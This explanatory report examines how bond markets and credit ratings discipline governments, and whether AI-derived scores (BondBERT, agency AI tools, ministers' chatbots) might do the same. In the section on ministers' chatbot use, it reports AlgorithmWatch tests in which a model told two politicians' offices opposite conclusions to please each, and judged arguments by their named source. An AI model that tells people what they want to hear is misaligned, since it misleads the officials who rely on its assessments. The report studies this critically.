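Investors can punish a government without any score to guide them. No agency had downgraded Britain when yields jumped. S&P and Fitch changed their outlooks to negative only afterwards, signalling that a downgrade had become more likely.

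Mosley's theory fits the episode well, because investors objected to a large increase in borrowing at a time of high inflation. The measure that caused the biggest political row, abolishing the top rate of income tax, would have cost only about £2 billion a year. Market discipline also stopped a Conservative government from cutting taxes, which shows that it does not always push governments to the right.

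It is hard to say how much the missing forecast mattered, because a published one would also have shown a large deficit. But investors did lose their usual check on the totals they cared about. In 2024, Parliament passed a law requiring an OBR assessment of any large package of tax or spending changes, though ministers can still reject the OBR's view. The market panic had helped to make an official forecast compulsory, and something similar could happen with an AI-derived score. One difference is that human economists are responsible for the OBR's forecasts.

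The memory of 2022 still seems to affect British budgets. In September 2026 gilt yields reached their highest level since 1998, according to Investment Week's *What the government bond sell-off means for UK investors* (2026). The following month John Healey presented his first Budget as chancellor (finance minister). He kept to the government's borrowing rules and put off the big decisions. Norman (2026) reported in *Healey avoids bond market backlash with 'placeholder Budget'* that investors took it calmly. According to the headline of Investment Week's *M&G Investments' Andrew Chorlton* (2026), a column by the head of bond investment at the fund manager M&G, the Budget had given the bond market what it wanted.

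Deutsche Bank estimated that the ten-year gilt yield had fallen by almost 25 basis points by 10 November, more than the equivalent yields in the United States or Germany (EconoTimes, *UK Gilt Yields Fall More Than Peers After Budget, Deutsche Bank Says*, 2026). The government planned to sell £250.6 billion of gilts over the year. Selling all of them at yields 25 basis points lower would save it about £630 million a year, a tiny part of what it spends. Avoiding another gilt crisis like the one in 2022 would be a much stronger reason for caution than that saving. But Healey may have wanted a cautious Budget anyway.

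### One retreat and three downgrades in the United States

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country. Share prices fell sharply. Investors usually buy American government bonds, called Treasuries, when shares fall, and for two days they did, but then they sold Treasuries as well as shares. The ten-year yield rose from about 4% on 4 April to about 4.5% on 9 April, and that afternoon Trump suspended most of the higher tariffs for 90 days. He said that people had been getting "yippy" and that he had been watching the bond market. *After Davos, Bond Markets Wield a New Big Stick* (Authers, 2026) treats the pause as a plain case of bond-market pressure.

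The bond market probably mattered, since Trump mentioned it himself, but share prices had also fallen about 12%, and business leaders and senators in his own party were complaining. He retreated only partially, keeping a 10% tariff on most imports and raising the one on Chinese goods to 125%, so investors changed the timing and targets of the policy more than its direction.

Tariffs are not among the totals on Mosley's list, but they raise import prices and so add to inflation, which is on the list. Investors also had several other reasons to sell. Some hedge funds, for example, had to unwind positions they had bought with borrowed money. Third Way, a Washington think tank, argues that economic news and expectations about the central bank cause most of the daily movement in American yields, and that budget policy affects them over weeks and months.

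All three agencies have taken away America's top rating, and none of the downgrades had much visible effect.

| Date | Agency | Change | Ten-year yield on the next trading day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 August 2011 | S&P | AAA to AA+ | Fell about 20 basis points |
| 1 August 2023 | Fitch | AAA to AA+ | Rose about 3 basis points |
| 16 May 2025 | Moody's | Aaa to Aa1 | Rose about 3 basis points |

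When S&P downgraded US debt in 2011, frightened investors bought more Treasuries because they still considered them the safest asset. Congress did not become more cautious after the third downgrade, either. Within two months it passed a tax and spending law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

Funds often don't rely mechanically on ratings when they hold US Treasuries. Their rules name Treasuries without mentioning a grade, so a fall from AAA to AA+ forces few sales. Even if funds wanted to sell, no other bond market is large enough to take the money. A score, whether it comes from a rating agency or an AI system, therefore has little power over a borrower whose bonds everyone needs to hold.

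Yields can also rise because investors expect faster growth, and with it higher interest rates. Funcas' *Prolonged Volatility and Bond Markets* (2025), a note from a Spanish research foundation, lists both growth prospects and worries about debt among the things that could move yields that year. In March 2025 the parties forming Germany's next government announced heavy borrowing for defence and infrastructure, and went ahead with the plan even though the ten-year yield rose by about 30 basis points in a day. Part of the rise in yields may have reflected expectations of growth rather than disapproval.

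### France since 2025

France's government lost a confidence vote on 8 September 2025 over a plan to save about €44 billion. Four days later Fitch cut France's rating from AA- to A+. The next prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, also had no majority. On 14 October he offered to suspend a 2023 reform that was raising the pension age from 62 to 64, which won him enough Socialist support to survive. S&P cut France's rating to A+ that Friday, and Moody's changed its outlook for France to negative a week later. Parliament approved the suspension in December.

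Agencies penalise generous pensions, so the golden straitjacket should have prevented a decision like this. Yet the spread over German bonds stayed close to 80 basis points through both downgrades. Investors had been charging France more since the inconclusive election of 2024, and the agencies told them little they didn't know. The downgrades also crossed no important threshold, because the ECB applies the same haircuts to bonds at every grade from AAA to A-. Lecornu estimated that the suspension would cost €400 million in 2026 and €1.8 billion in 2027, which is too little to change the deficit much.

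The pressure returned with the next budget. In October 2026 Moody's left France's rating unchanged, which Euronews' *Debt* (2026) called "a brief respite", but kept its negative outlook. *France's latest debt warning describes a country where governance is breaking down* (Ma, 2026) quotes the agency's concern about "the fragmentation of France's political landscape". A week later Fitch also cut its outlook to negative (Euronews, *France pushes 'responsible' 2027 budget as Fitch cuts debt outlook to 'negative'*, 2026). S&P did the same at the end of November, which the economy minister called a "warning" (Euronews, *France's credit outlook cut to negative by S&P*, 2026). All three agencies were then signalling a possible downgrade, five months before a presidential election.

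Breen and McMenamin's results suggest why investors might worry about France, where the parties are far apart and no coalition binds them to a budget. But market discipline is badly suited to this problem because, although it can make a majority drop a policy, as in Britain, it cannot create a majority. An opposition party that votes down a budget may even gain if voters blame the government for the higher borrowing costs.

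### Elections and debt relief in poorer countries

Brooks, Cunha and Mosley (2019) argue in *Elections, Ideology and Experience?* that investors do not charge emerging-market governments more whenever the left wins an election, even though one might expect this if Mosley is right that investors watch everything in those markets. Some elections have caused dramatic movements in borrowing costs, but neither elections in general nor victories for the left are associated with significant changes, because investors learn too little from a party's label about what it will do.

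In the best-known dramatic case, Brazil's spread over American bonds passed 2,000 basis points in 2002 as investors prepared for the election of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former trade union leader. Lula promised to honour the debt and ran large primary surpluses, and the spread fell to about 500 by the end of 2003. Brooks and colleagues could say that investors had misjudged him. Friedman could reply that Lula had put on the straitjacket, and that studies find no lasting penalty for left-wing governments partly because those governments have learned to adopt policies investors accept.

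Fear of a downgrade may have led some governments to turn down help. In April 2020 the G20 group of large economies offered 73 poor countries the Debt Service Suspension Initiative, which let them postpone payments on loans from other governments. Rating agencies do not count relief from official lenders as a default, but the G20 had also called on private lenders to join, and losses for bondholders would count. Moody's put several applicants, including Pakistan, Senegal and Ethiopia, on review for a downgrade. Kenya's finance minister declined the offer that May, citing restrictive terms and the risk to the country's access to bond markets, but Kenya joined in January 2021. Eventually, 48 of the 73 countries took part.

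Third World Network reports that agencies downgraded 56% of the African countries they rated in 2020, so the fear of a downgrade was understandable. It also argues that many governments in distress keep paying their lenders, at the expense of development, to avoid losing access to markets. But there is little evidence about governments' motives. Some had little to gain from the initiative, and others disliked its limits on new borrowing.

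Governments that feared a market penalty for joining the initiative seem to have been mistaken. The economists Valentin Lang, David Mihalyi and Andrea Presbitero later compared eligible countries with similar ineligible ones. Spreads fell further in the eligible countries, and most where the relief was largest. Investors apparently cared more about the cash a government saved than about any stigma. The governments that held back may have given up relief to avoid a penalty that bondholders would not have imposed.

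Seeking deeper relief was riskier. Ethiopia said in January 2021 that it would seek to restructure its debt, permanently changing the terms, and Fitch and S&P downgraded it within weeks. Zambia joined the initiative, then also asked its bondholders for a delay. They refused, and Zambia missed a payment in November 2020. Third World Network accuses the agencies of bias for treating this as a sign of insolvency, but a missed payment is a default under any agency's definition, and Zambia's ratings were already very low.

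### Kenya, 2024

Kenya's government came under pressure from its lenders and its citizens at the same time. In February 2024 it borrowed dollars at more than 10% interest, mainly to repay a $2 billion bond due in June. Its loan programme with the IMF required more revenue, and its finance bill would have raised about $2.7 billion in new taxes. Young Kenyans organised protests across the country. On 25 June parliament passed the bill, protesters broke into the building and police opened fire. President William Ruto withdrew the bill the next day.

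Moody's cut Kenya's rating from B3 to Caa1 on 8 July because it thought the government had become less able to raise revenue. Fitch and S&P each cut their ratings by one notch in August.

Ruto therefore kept enough discretion to abandon taxes that his lenders wanted, and a downgrade was part of the cost. But he had not escaped the arithmetic. The government cut spending, borrowed more than it had planned, and brought back some of the taxes in a new law that December. The downgrades did not close the bond market to Kenya. It borrowed another $1.5 billion in February 2025 at just under 10%, slightly less than it had paid a year earlier. (This doesn't prove the downgrades harmless, since the earlier price included a fear that Kenya would fail to repay the June bond.)

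Third World Network describes two milder cases. Colombia suspended its own deficit limit in June 2025, and S&P and Moody's downgraded it, but investors reacted little at first. Indonesia announced free school meals and other spending in January 2025, and Moody's changed the country's outlook to negative in February 2026. Yields and spreads barely moved there either, but the government cut the meals budget and health funding to meet its deficit target. Third World Network takes these cuts as evidence of the agencies' influence. They may be, although Indonesian law already limits the deficit to 3% of GDP.

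Governments in poorer countries have another reason to protect their rating. *Sovereign Risk Ceilings* (Zelezetskii, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2026) explains that agencies rarely rate a company much above its own government, because they assume a bankrupt state will seize or block the foreign currency that companies need to pay their debts. Agencies have allowed exceptions since the late 1990s, but these are rare in poorer countries. A downgrade of the government can therefore raise borrowing costs for power companies and banks whose own finances are sound. The rule is a crude measure of the risk. According to Moody's own data, over three-quarters of the companies and local governments it rated in emerging markets did not default during their government's debt crisis.

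### What protects a borrower

Economists usually say a government has more freedom when it borrows in its own currency, its central bank will buy its bonds in a crisis, its debt is not due for many years, and its lenders are unlikely to withdraw.

| | Currency of the debt | Can the central bank buy bonds? | Average time to repayment | Foreign lenders' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Dollars | Yes, without limit | About 6 years | About 30% |
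| Britain | Pounds | Yes, without limit | About 14 years | About 30% |
| France | Euros | Yes, but the ECB sets conditions | About 8 years | Just over half |
| Kenya | About half in foreign currencies | Only debt in shillings | Uneven, with large single repayments | About half |

The currency a government borrows in matters most in a crisis. Suppose a government has debt of 70% of GDP, half of it in dollars, and its currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar. Each dollar now costs 25% more in local money, so the dollar debt grows from 35% of GDP to almost 44% without any new borrowing. Britain faced no such jump when the pound fell in 2022, because almost all its debt was in pounds.

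Long-maturity debt shields a government's budget from higher yields for years, but it does not shield voters from higher borrowing costs. In Britain, higher yields affected households within days. The average two-year fixed mortgage rate rose from about 4.7% to over 6.5% within a month, and support for Truss's party collapsed in the polls.

When a central bank supports a government's bonds, it sets the terms. The Bank of England set a fixed end date for its bond purchases, which gave Truss just over two weeks to calm investors. Under a programme created in 2022, the ECB can buy a government's bonds when their spread widens without good reason, but only if the government is following the EU's budget rules. France has been under the EU's procedure for excessive deficits since 2024, so it would have to satisfy officials in Brussels and Frankfurt before it could count on the ECB's help.

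Governments are usually advised to borrow from domestic investors. The political economist Natalya Naqvi reports from interviews that foreign investors in emerging markets move their money more often than local ones, and so have more effect on prices. *International financial subordination in the age of asset manager capitalism* (Bonizzi and Kaltenbrunner, 2024) finds that the threat of foreign investors leaving emerging markets depends increasingly on global conditions and on which countries the benchmark indices include. A government can therefore lose lenders without having done anything to displease them, and no change of policy will bring them back. But the forced sellers in Britain were British pension funds, which had been expected to hold gilts for decades. Whether lenders have borrowed to buy the bonds can matter more than where they live.

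Britain did better than France on all four conditions, yet its government gave way within four weeks, while France's suspended a pension reform and paid hardly anything extra to borrow. The conditions seem to determine how much damage investors can do once they are alarmed, but they are less useful than Mosley's totals for predicting what will alarm them. Truss wanted to borrow an extra £45 billion a year, while Lecornu's concession cost less than €2 billion.

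The other difference was inflation, which was about 1% in France in 2025 but close to 10% in Britain in 2022. The Bank of England was raising interest rates and preparing to sell gilts when it had to start buying them. A central bank in that position can support the bond market for a fortnight, but it cannot keep financing a government's plans without making inflation worse.

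## Where are AI-derived scores already used to judge governments and companies?

Investors did not need AI to turn against Truss's budget or to tolerate France's pension decision. But by late 2026, rating agencies, banks, funds and ministries were all using it, for three different purposes.

| What the AI does | Example | What people can check it against | Who acts on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
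| Predicts a human rating | A model that forecasts downgrades by S&P | The agency's later decision | Investors who want to sell early |
| Informs a trade | A program that scores news about government bonds | Later bond prices | Traders and fund managers |
| Judges a policy before a government adopts it | A chatbot that assesses a draft law | Very little, since nobody sees what the alternative would have done | Ministers and officials |

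The five-step argument needs a score that judges a policy and also informs trades.

### What rating agencies leave to people

Committees of people still decide credit ratings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, observed real and mock committee meetings for its *Credit Rating Agencies multi-firm review* (2025). It reported that a committee had assigned every new rating at the firms it examined and that no member had a veto. British law defines a rating as an opinion of creditworthiness, and the FCA wants analysts' work to remain the basis of that opinion as agencies automate more of the process.

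Some committees examined recommendations less closely than others. The FCA saw little challenge from members who joined remotely, and some chairs had to ask whether colleagues had had enough time to read the papers. Some firms also had procedures for holding committees by email. AI didn't cause these weaknesses, but they would make it easier for AI to determine the decision in practice while people still voted on it. There is no evidence that this has happened with a sovereign rating.

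AI may have more influence between committee meetings. Agencies have to review sovereign ratings every six months and other ratings at least once a year, and they are supposed to monitor them in between. The FCA expects AI to help agencies notice risks earlier if they govern it well, according to its *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026). A system that selects which countries a committee reviews early could affect ratings even if it doesn't assign them. The European Union's guidelines on agencies' internal controls, which took effect in October 2026, also cover how agencies govern AI, according to RegAlert's *Final report on guidelines on internal controls for benchmark administrators* (2025).

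Rating agencies have publicly limited their AI tools to research and analysis and have not used them to generate ratings, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. Morningstar DBRS, the agency whose grade kept Portugal's bonds eligible at the ECB in 2016, gives a similar account. Asked about AI in *Letter from CEO Kunal Kapoor* (2026), its president, Detlef Scholz, listed helping clients navigate rating methods, publishing opinions faster, improving data and "making our processes as efficient as possible". The last of these could cover many uses.

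### What the agencies' owners sell to lenders

The companies that own the rating agencies use AI more freely in the products they sell to banks. In June 2026 S&P Global launched Credit Memo Builder, which drafts the document that a bank's loan committee reads before deciding whether to lend (S&P Global, 2026). S&P Global (2026) explained in a research note that month that AI agents work out what information the memo needs, fetch it and manage the drafting. They draw on accounts, news, earnings calls and forecasts. For companies that no agency has rated, they can use a credit score from a statistical model, so some companies are already judged by a score that no rating committee set.

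Moody's (2026) told investors that a large American bank uses its AI agents to produce 35% to 40% of each credit memo, and that some banks in Asia and the Middle East have cut decision times by up to 80%. These figures come from the company selling the agents, and they measure time saved rather than whether the banks made better loans. S&P Global (2026) warns that the technology behind CreditCompanion, its AI research assistant, "may produce inaccurate responses".

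Tools like these could make the existing ratings more influential. In the S&P Global survey, 90% of participants said data from rating agencies was of high or medium importance. Moody's wants its data to become a "trusted context layer for AI" and is making it available through outside systems such as Claude. A fund manager who asks an AI assistant about Italy might mistake the answer for an independent opinion when much of it came from Moody's analysts. If several funds did the same, they would seem to have reached the same view as Moody's independently, although only Moody's analysts had studied the country.

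### Predicting what an agency will do

Researchers have tried for years to reproduce credit ratings by machine. In 2024, Felix Drinkall, Janet Pierrehumbert and Stefan Zohren at Oxford tested how well generative language models forecast companies' ratings (published in 2025). The models handled text well but were weaker with numbers, and they did worse than XGBoost, a decision-tree method, given financial and economic data plus a numerical summary of company texts. Afonso and colleagues later applied XGBoost to EU countries.

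That finding applies to the models of 2024. A current system can write and run its own XGBoost program and then read the company's annual report, so investors no longer learn much from comparing language models with older methods. A more useful test would measure how well the whole system predicts downgrades that happened after its training ended, since it may have memorized earlier ones.

Other researchers have looked beyond companies' accounts to which investors hold their bonds. In a study published in June 2025, academics from Harvard, Chicago Booth, New York University and Princeton applied machine learning to these holdings. The DESK reports that the method could detect downgrades and explained differences in credit spreads better than models built on traditional risk measures. This is plausible, because a fund with good analysts may sell a bond before an agency downgrades it. But the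 method might work less well if many investors traded on the score, because their trades would change the holdings it learns from and the score would partly reflect its own effect on the market.

Predicting a rating is also different from predicting a default, because a model that copied Moody's perfectly would copy its mistakes too. An investor might still pay for such a model, since anyone who foresees the loss of investment grade can sell the government's bonds before funds whose rules force them to sell after the downgrade. The government's borrowing costs would then rise before Moody's rating committee met, and researchers who compared spreads just before and after the downgrade would underestimate its effect.

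### How one system turns news into a number

BondBERT scores news about government bonds. *BondBERT* (Barter, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that good economic news tends to raise share prices but often lowers bond prices, because investors expect higher interest rates. A program trained on news about shares can therefore be wrong about whether news will raise or lower bond prices. The researchers, at the universities of Bristol and Cardiff, built BondBERT in four steps.

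1. They collected about 17,000 articles from 2018 to 2021 on topics such as inflation, interest rates and the bond market.
2. They had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, give each article a number from −1 to +1 for its immediate effect on bond prices. In their examples, an unexpected interest-rate cut by the Bank of England gets 0.8, a routine schedule of government borrowing gets 0, and inflation at a 30-year high gets −0.9.
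3. They sorted the articles into negative, neutral and positive groups, and used equal numbers from each to train a language model that already knew financial text.
4. For a new article, the trained model gives a probability for each group. A formula turns these into a score:

> score = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

Suppose BondBERT is given a report that the government will borrow to pay for tax cuts, and it assigns probabilities of 10% positive, 20% neutral and 70% negative. The score is (0.10 − 0.70) / 0.80, or −0.75. If it then assigns an article about pension administration 1% positive, 92% neutral and 7% negative, the score is (0.01 − 0.07) / 0.08, which is also −0.75. The formula leaves out the neutral probability, so an article that is almost certainly neutral can score as badly as one that is probably negative.

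Barter and colleagues chose the formula because removing the neutral part amplifies the signal they were looking for. A trader would need to see the three probabilities, not just the final number, to tell the two articles apart.

In a test on news and prices from January 2022 to January 2025, a period that includes the Truss budget, BondBERT's scores were positively correlated with the returns of the ten most actively traded British government bonds. Price forecasts that used the scores were more accurate than forecasts based on three other financial language models. Two of those models ran on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of how BondBERT would do against the best models of 2026.

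The training numbers also came from another model's estimates of prices. Barter and colleagues compared some estimates with known market reactions, but accept that the method can introduce errors and bias.

A correlation between scores and returns suggests that BondBERT's scores roughly match how investors interpret news, but it does not show that investors saw the scores or traded on them. BondBERT also estimates only how prices will react, so a tax cut that eventually paid for itself would score badly if it frightened investors on the day it was announced.

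A government could still use a program like this to judge its own policies. Its finance ministry could run a draft budget speech through the program and soften or drop the proposals that scored worst. Investors would then have influenced the budget without selling any bonds, and nobody outside the ministry would know which proposals had changed.

### Norway's fund and JPMorgan's votes

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, has gone further than most investors in using AI to judge companies. It uses language models to check companies that enter its portfolio for signs of forced labour, corruption and fraud. Anthropic quoted the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, in its marketing for Claude. He called Claude indispensable and credited it with saving the fund's managers 213,000 hours of work, according to *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame*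 (Nordseth, 2026). The fund later admitted that it should have turned down the request to take part. Experts whom Nordseth cites worried that the endorsement could create a conflict of interest when the fund next buys AI services.

The hours saved show that the fund uses Claude heavily, but they don't measure how often Claude flags an innocent company or misses a guilty one. If the fund sold its holding in a company by mistake, the company might never find out that an AI system had started the process.

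JPMorgan's asset management arm uses AI to help decide how it votes as a shareholder. Big investors vote at thousands of company meetings a year, and many have relied on recommendations from two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026 JPMorgan stopped using such advisers for its American votes and introduced Proxy IQ, an in-house AI platform. The platform analyses data from more than 3,000 meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, who remain responsible for the votes.

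Proxy advisers resemble rating agencies, because a few firms supply opinions that many investors follow. JPMorgan's decision therefore weakens one part of the five-step argument. If each large investor builds its own system, companies will face many private scores instead of two influential public ones, and no single score will have the power over companies that a Moody's rating has over governments. But if those private systems ran on the same few underlying models and made the same mistakes, a company could in effect face a single opinion, with no published method to criticise and no agency to appeal to.

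Both examples concern companies. A fund could use the same technology to assess a government before buying its bonds, and some probably do, but they have little reason to publish the results.

### What ministers ask chatbots

Governments have started to consult AI about their own policies. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, collects what is known about this in Germany, Switzerland and Britain.

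Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, especially Claude, to structure his thoughts. He asks for two or three more ideas, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. The chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said that he tried an AI tool on a planned pension law and was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording".

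In the summer of 2025, more than 6,000 British officials were using Redbox, the government's own chatbot, and sending it 30,000 messages a week. The government was winding it down by October, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. A freedom of information request for the prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, produced seven fairly simple questions, including which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

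None of this amounts to handing over decisions, and AlgorithmWatch doesn't claim that it does. A minister who argues with a chatbot for an hour may think more carefully than one who reads a single briefing. But outsiders can't tell whether a minister is using a chatbot this way, because almost nobody publishes the prompts or the answers.

AlgorithmWatch also ran small experiments to see how easily a model's verdict on a policy would change. In one, the model answered two emails about regulating AI, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and one from the office of Merz, a Christian Democrat. It replied to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to Merz's office that the evidence favoured caution, both with medium confidence.

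AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also took different positions. Esken's supported strong rules, while Merz's expressed concern about the burden on business, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test is better evidence that a model may tell people what they want to hear than that it reacts to party labels.

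In another experiment, the model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1, and only the named source changed. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to a Swiss university institute and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The second score was lower because the model rated that attribution implausible. Doubting the attribution was reasonable, but the argument was equally strong in both cases.

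In a test closer to public finance, a model also judged a case for fiscal conservatism less credible because it was attributed to the Social Democrats. If a system that scored budgets behaved like this, it could give a centre-left government a worse mark than a conservative one for identical cuts. That would resemble the lower ratings that Barta found for centre-left governments, though the cause would be different. These were a handful of examples, and AlgorithmWatch reports that similar changes sometimes made no difference.

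### Did a chatbot design the American tariffs?

The most famous suspected case of AI policymaking is the set of tariffs that Trump announced on 2 April 2025. Observers soon worked out the formula for most of the rates. Officials had divided America's trade deficit in goods with each country by America's imports from that country, then halved the result, with a minimum of 10%. For the European Union, the deficit was about $236 billion and imports were about $606 billion, a ratio of 39%. Half of that, rounded up, gave a tariff of 20%.

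The US Trade Representative's office published a formula with two extra terms, one for how strongly imports respond to prices and one for how far tariffs raise prices. It set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1, so they cancel out.

People then found that several chatbots suggested much the same calculation when asked for a simple way to eliminate trade deficits, though the chatbots also warned that it was crude and risky. AlgorithmWatch treats this as an example of AI influence but calls it "admittedly unprovable". The evidence is weak because dividing a deficit by imports is an obvious way to get a number quickly, and the people who asked the chatbots already knew which answer they were looking for. Records of what the officials typed into chatbots before the announcement could settle the matter, but nobody has published any.

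Even if a chatbot did supply the formula, the episode would not fit the five-step argument. The chatbot would have proposed a policy, and investors would not have known that it came from a machine. Market pressure probably helped make Trump suspend most of the higher tariffs, so it would have pushed a government away from machine advice.

### Has an AI-derived score moved a government's borrowing costs?

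There is no known case of an AI-derived score of a government's policy changing what that government pays to borrow. Tests of BondBERT compare its scores with prices that investors had set without it. Norway's fund and JPMorgan apply their systems to companies, and ministers' questions to chatbots rarely become public.

AI-derived scores could affect bond spreads without anyone being able to detect it. When S&P downgrades a country, researchers know the hour and can check how the spread moved. A fund that sells Italian bonds because its own AI system gave the budget a lower score makes no announcement, and other investors may be selling at the same time because of the same news. Convincing evidence would require a public score that changed on a day without other news, and a spread that moved soon afterwards. The evidence would be stronger if the score had changed because of an error, since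 no real event could then explain the movement.

An AI-derived score could also gain power through rules, as credit ratings did, but that has been slow even for an established agency. Scholz of Morningstar DBRS, which has rated borrowers for 50 years, complains in Kapoor's letter that bond-index rules and investment mandates that "often go unreviewed for decades at a time" protect its larger rivals. The agency has made progress where institutions agreed to recognise its ratings. The bank BNY Mellon recently added them to its collateral management platform, and they now count under Japan's solvency rules.

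## Do people still depart from a machine's score when departing costs them?

Judges, nurses and doctors have worked with algorithmic scores for years, and some of them face consequences for disagreeing, usually blame, extra work or a bad performance review, whereas a government would face higher borrowing costs. Most of the scores also come from simpler tools than today's AI systems. But researchers can count how often these professionals disagree with a score, and nobody has managed to do that for finance ministers.

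### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms, which may include money bail, a sum the defendant has to post before leaving jail. From March 2011 to June 2013, court staff in Kentucky used a checklist to predict which defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Staff added points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An officer then phoned a judge, who decided within minutes.

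In June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for every low- or moderate-risk defendant. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing, in about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Release without money bail became about 50% more common in the low- and moderate-risk cases.

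Some of that increase came from the risk level, which officers previously could leave out but now had to mention. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

Most judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, so Albright suggests that it worked by reducing blame. Suppose a judge sees a one-in-ten chance that a defendant will offend if released without money bail, and rates the public blame that would follow at 10. The expected blame is then 1. Requiring money bail also brings some blame, say 0.8, so the judge requires it. If the judge can point to an official recommendation, the blame for an offense might fall to 7 and the expected blame to 0.7, so the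 judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the estimated risk is still one in ten.

Albright's results fit this account, but judges who simply respected the legislature's wishes could have produced the same results. The duty to give a reason began at the same time as the recommendation, so it may have caused part of the effect.

Many judges still rejected the recommendation to release defendants without money bail. Before the law, they released 32% of all defendants this way, and the law recommended it for 90%. An increase of half would bring the share to roughly 50%, so judges were still rejecting the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the same reform earlier, found that its effect on releases faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits.

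### Which judges override, and when

Judges in the same system can treat the same tool very differently. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that 15% of judges followed advice to release a defendant less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges' age, area and previous job helped to predict how often they did so, but half of the variation remained unexplained. The judges who mostly followed the advice released over three times as many defendants as those who mostly ignored it, and the two groups' defendants reoffended at the same rate.

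Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia, which had given judges risk scores for sentencing since 2002. Both states wanted fewer people in jail or prison, but many judges ignored the recommendations, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. In later work on Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Young people reoffend more, so the algorithm gave them higher scores, but many judges consider youth a reason for mercy. Those judges departed from the scores because of what they thought a sentence was for, and a more accurate score would not have changed that.

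Overrides are often mistakes, however. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in an American city. Because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers developed methods to estimate those outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most overrides were no better than random. A small minority of judges did seem to know something useful that the algorithm didn't account for.

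Elections make some overrides politically risky. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges seeking another term in competitive partisan elections became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed. A judge worried about voters might have detained the same people without any algorithm, but the score does seem to make an unpopular release harder to defend. When a man freed on low bail in Milwaukee later killed people, critics of the district attorney pointed out that the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment.

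Voters' influence is one reason judges in the same state may use a score differently. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges weighing scores against bureaucratic, legal and political pressures as they try to protect their legitimacy. A judge can cite a score when it supports a decision and play it down when it doesn't.

There is little evidence on whether judges override recommendations less often when they have to explain themselves. New Jersey requires judges to explain any departure in writing, but it introduced this rule in 2017 while almost abolishing money bail, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. A proper test would require written reasons from a randomly chosen half of judges. Kentucky's experience suggests only that requiring a two-word spoken reason does little to discourage overrides.

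### A target at a UnitedHealth subsidiary

Employers can penalize disagreement much more heavily. The best-documented case comes from naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought it in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing the patient with six million others in a database. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans that the government pays to cover older and disabled people.

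Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth's target for its case managers in 2022 was to keep their patients' total time in nursing homes within 3% of the algorithm's prediction. In 2023 the company tightened the target to less than 1%. Former employees said that case managers who missed it could be disciplined or fired, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

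The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. One case manager had 27 patients when Ross and Herman visited. If the algorithm had predicted 17 days for each, the total would have been 459 days, and 1% of that is about four and a half days. Letting a single patient stay an extra week would have meant missing the target unless others left early.

UnitedHealth replied that the target was one of several measures of performance, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. The company has since given a fuller account in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, as it now calls the case managers, can approve more care, but only a physician can refuse it. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan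 discharges and to help choose when to review a case. The company maintains that its physicians do not rely on the algorithm when they refuse care.

Even if that is entirely true, the target could still have shortened stays. Care coordinators could grant a patient more days without asking a doctor, and the target gave them a reason not to. Physicians would then receive more cases, and even if they judged each one independently, patients whose coordinators would once have approved another week could now be refused. Some evidence also suggests that physicians used the prediction. Ross and Herman found a 2019 record, from before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, in which a naviHealth medical director cited an estimate of 16.6 days when concluding that a patient no longer qualified for coverage.

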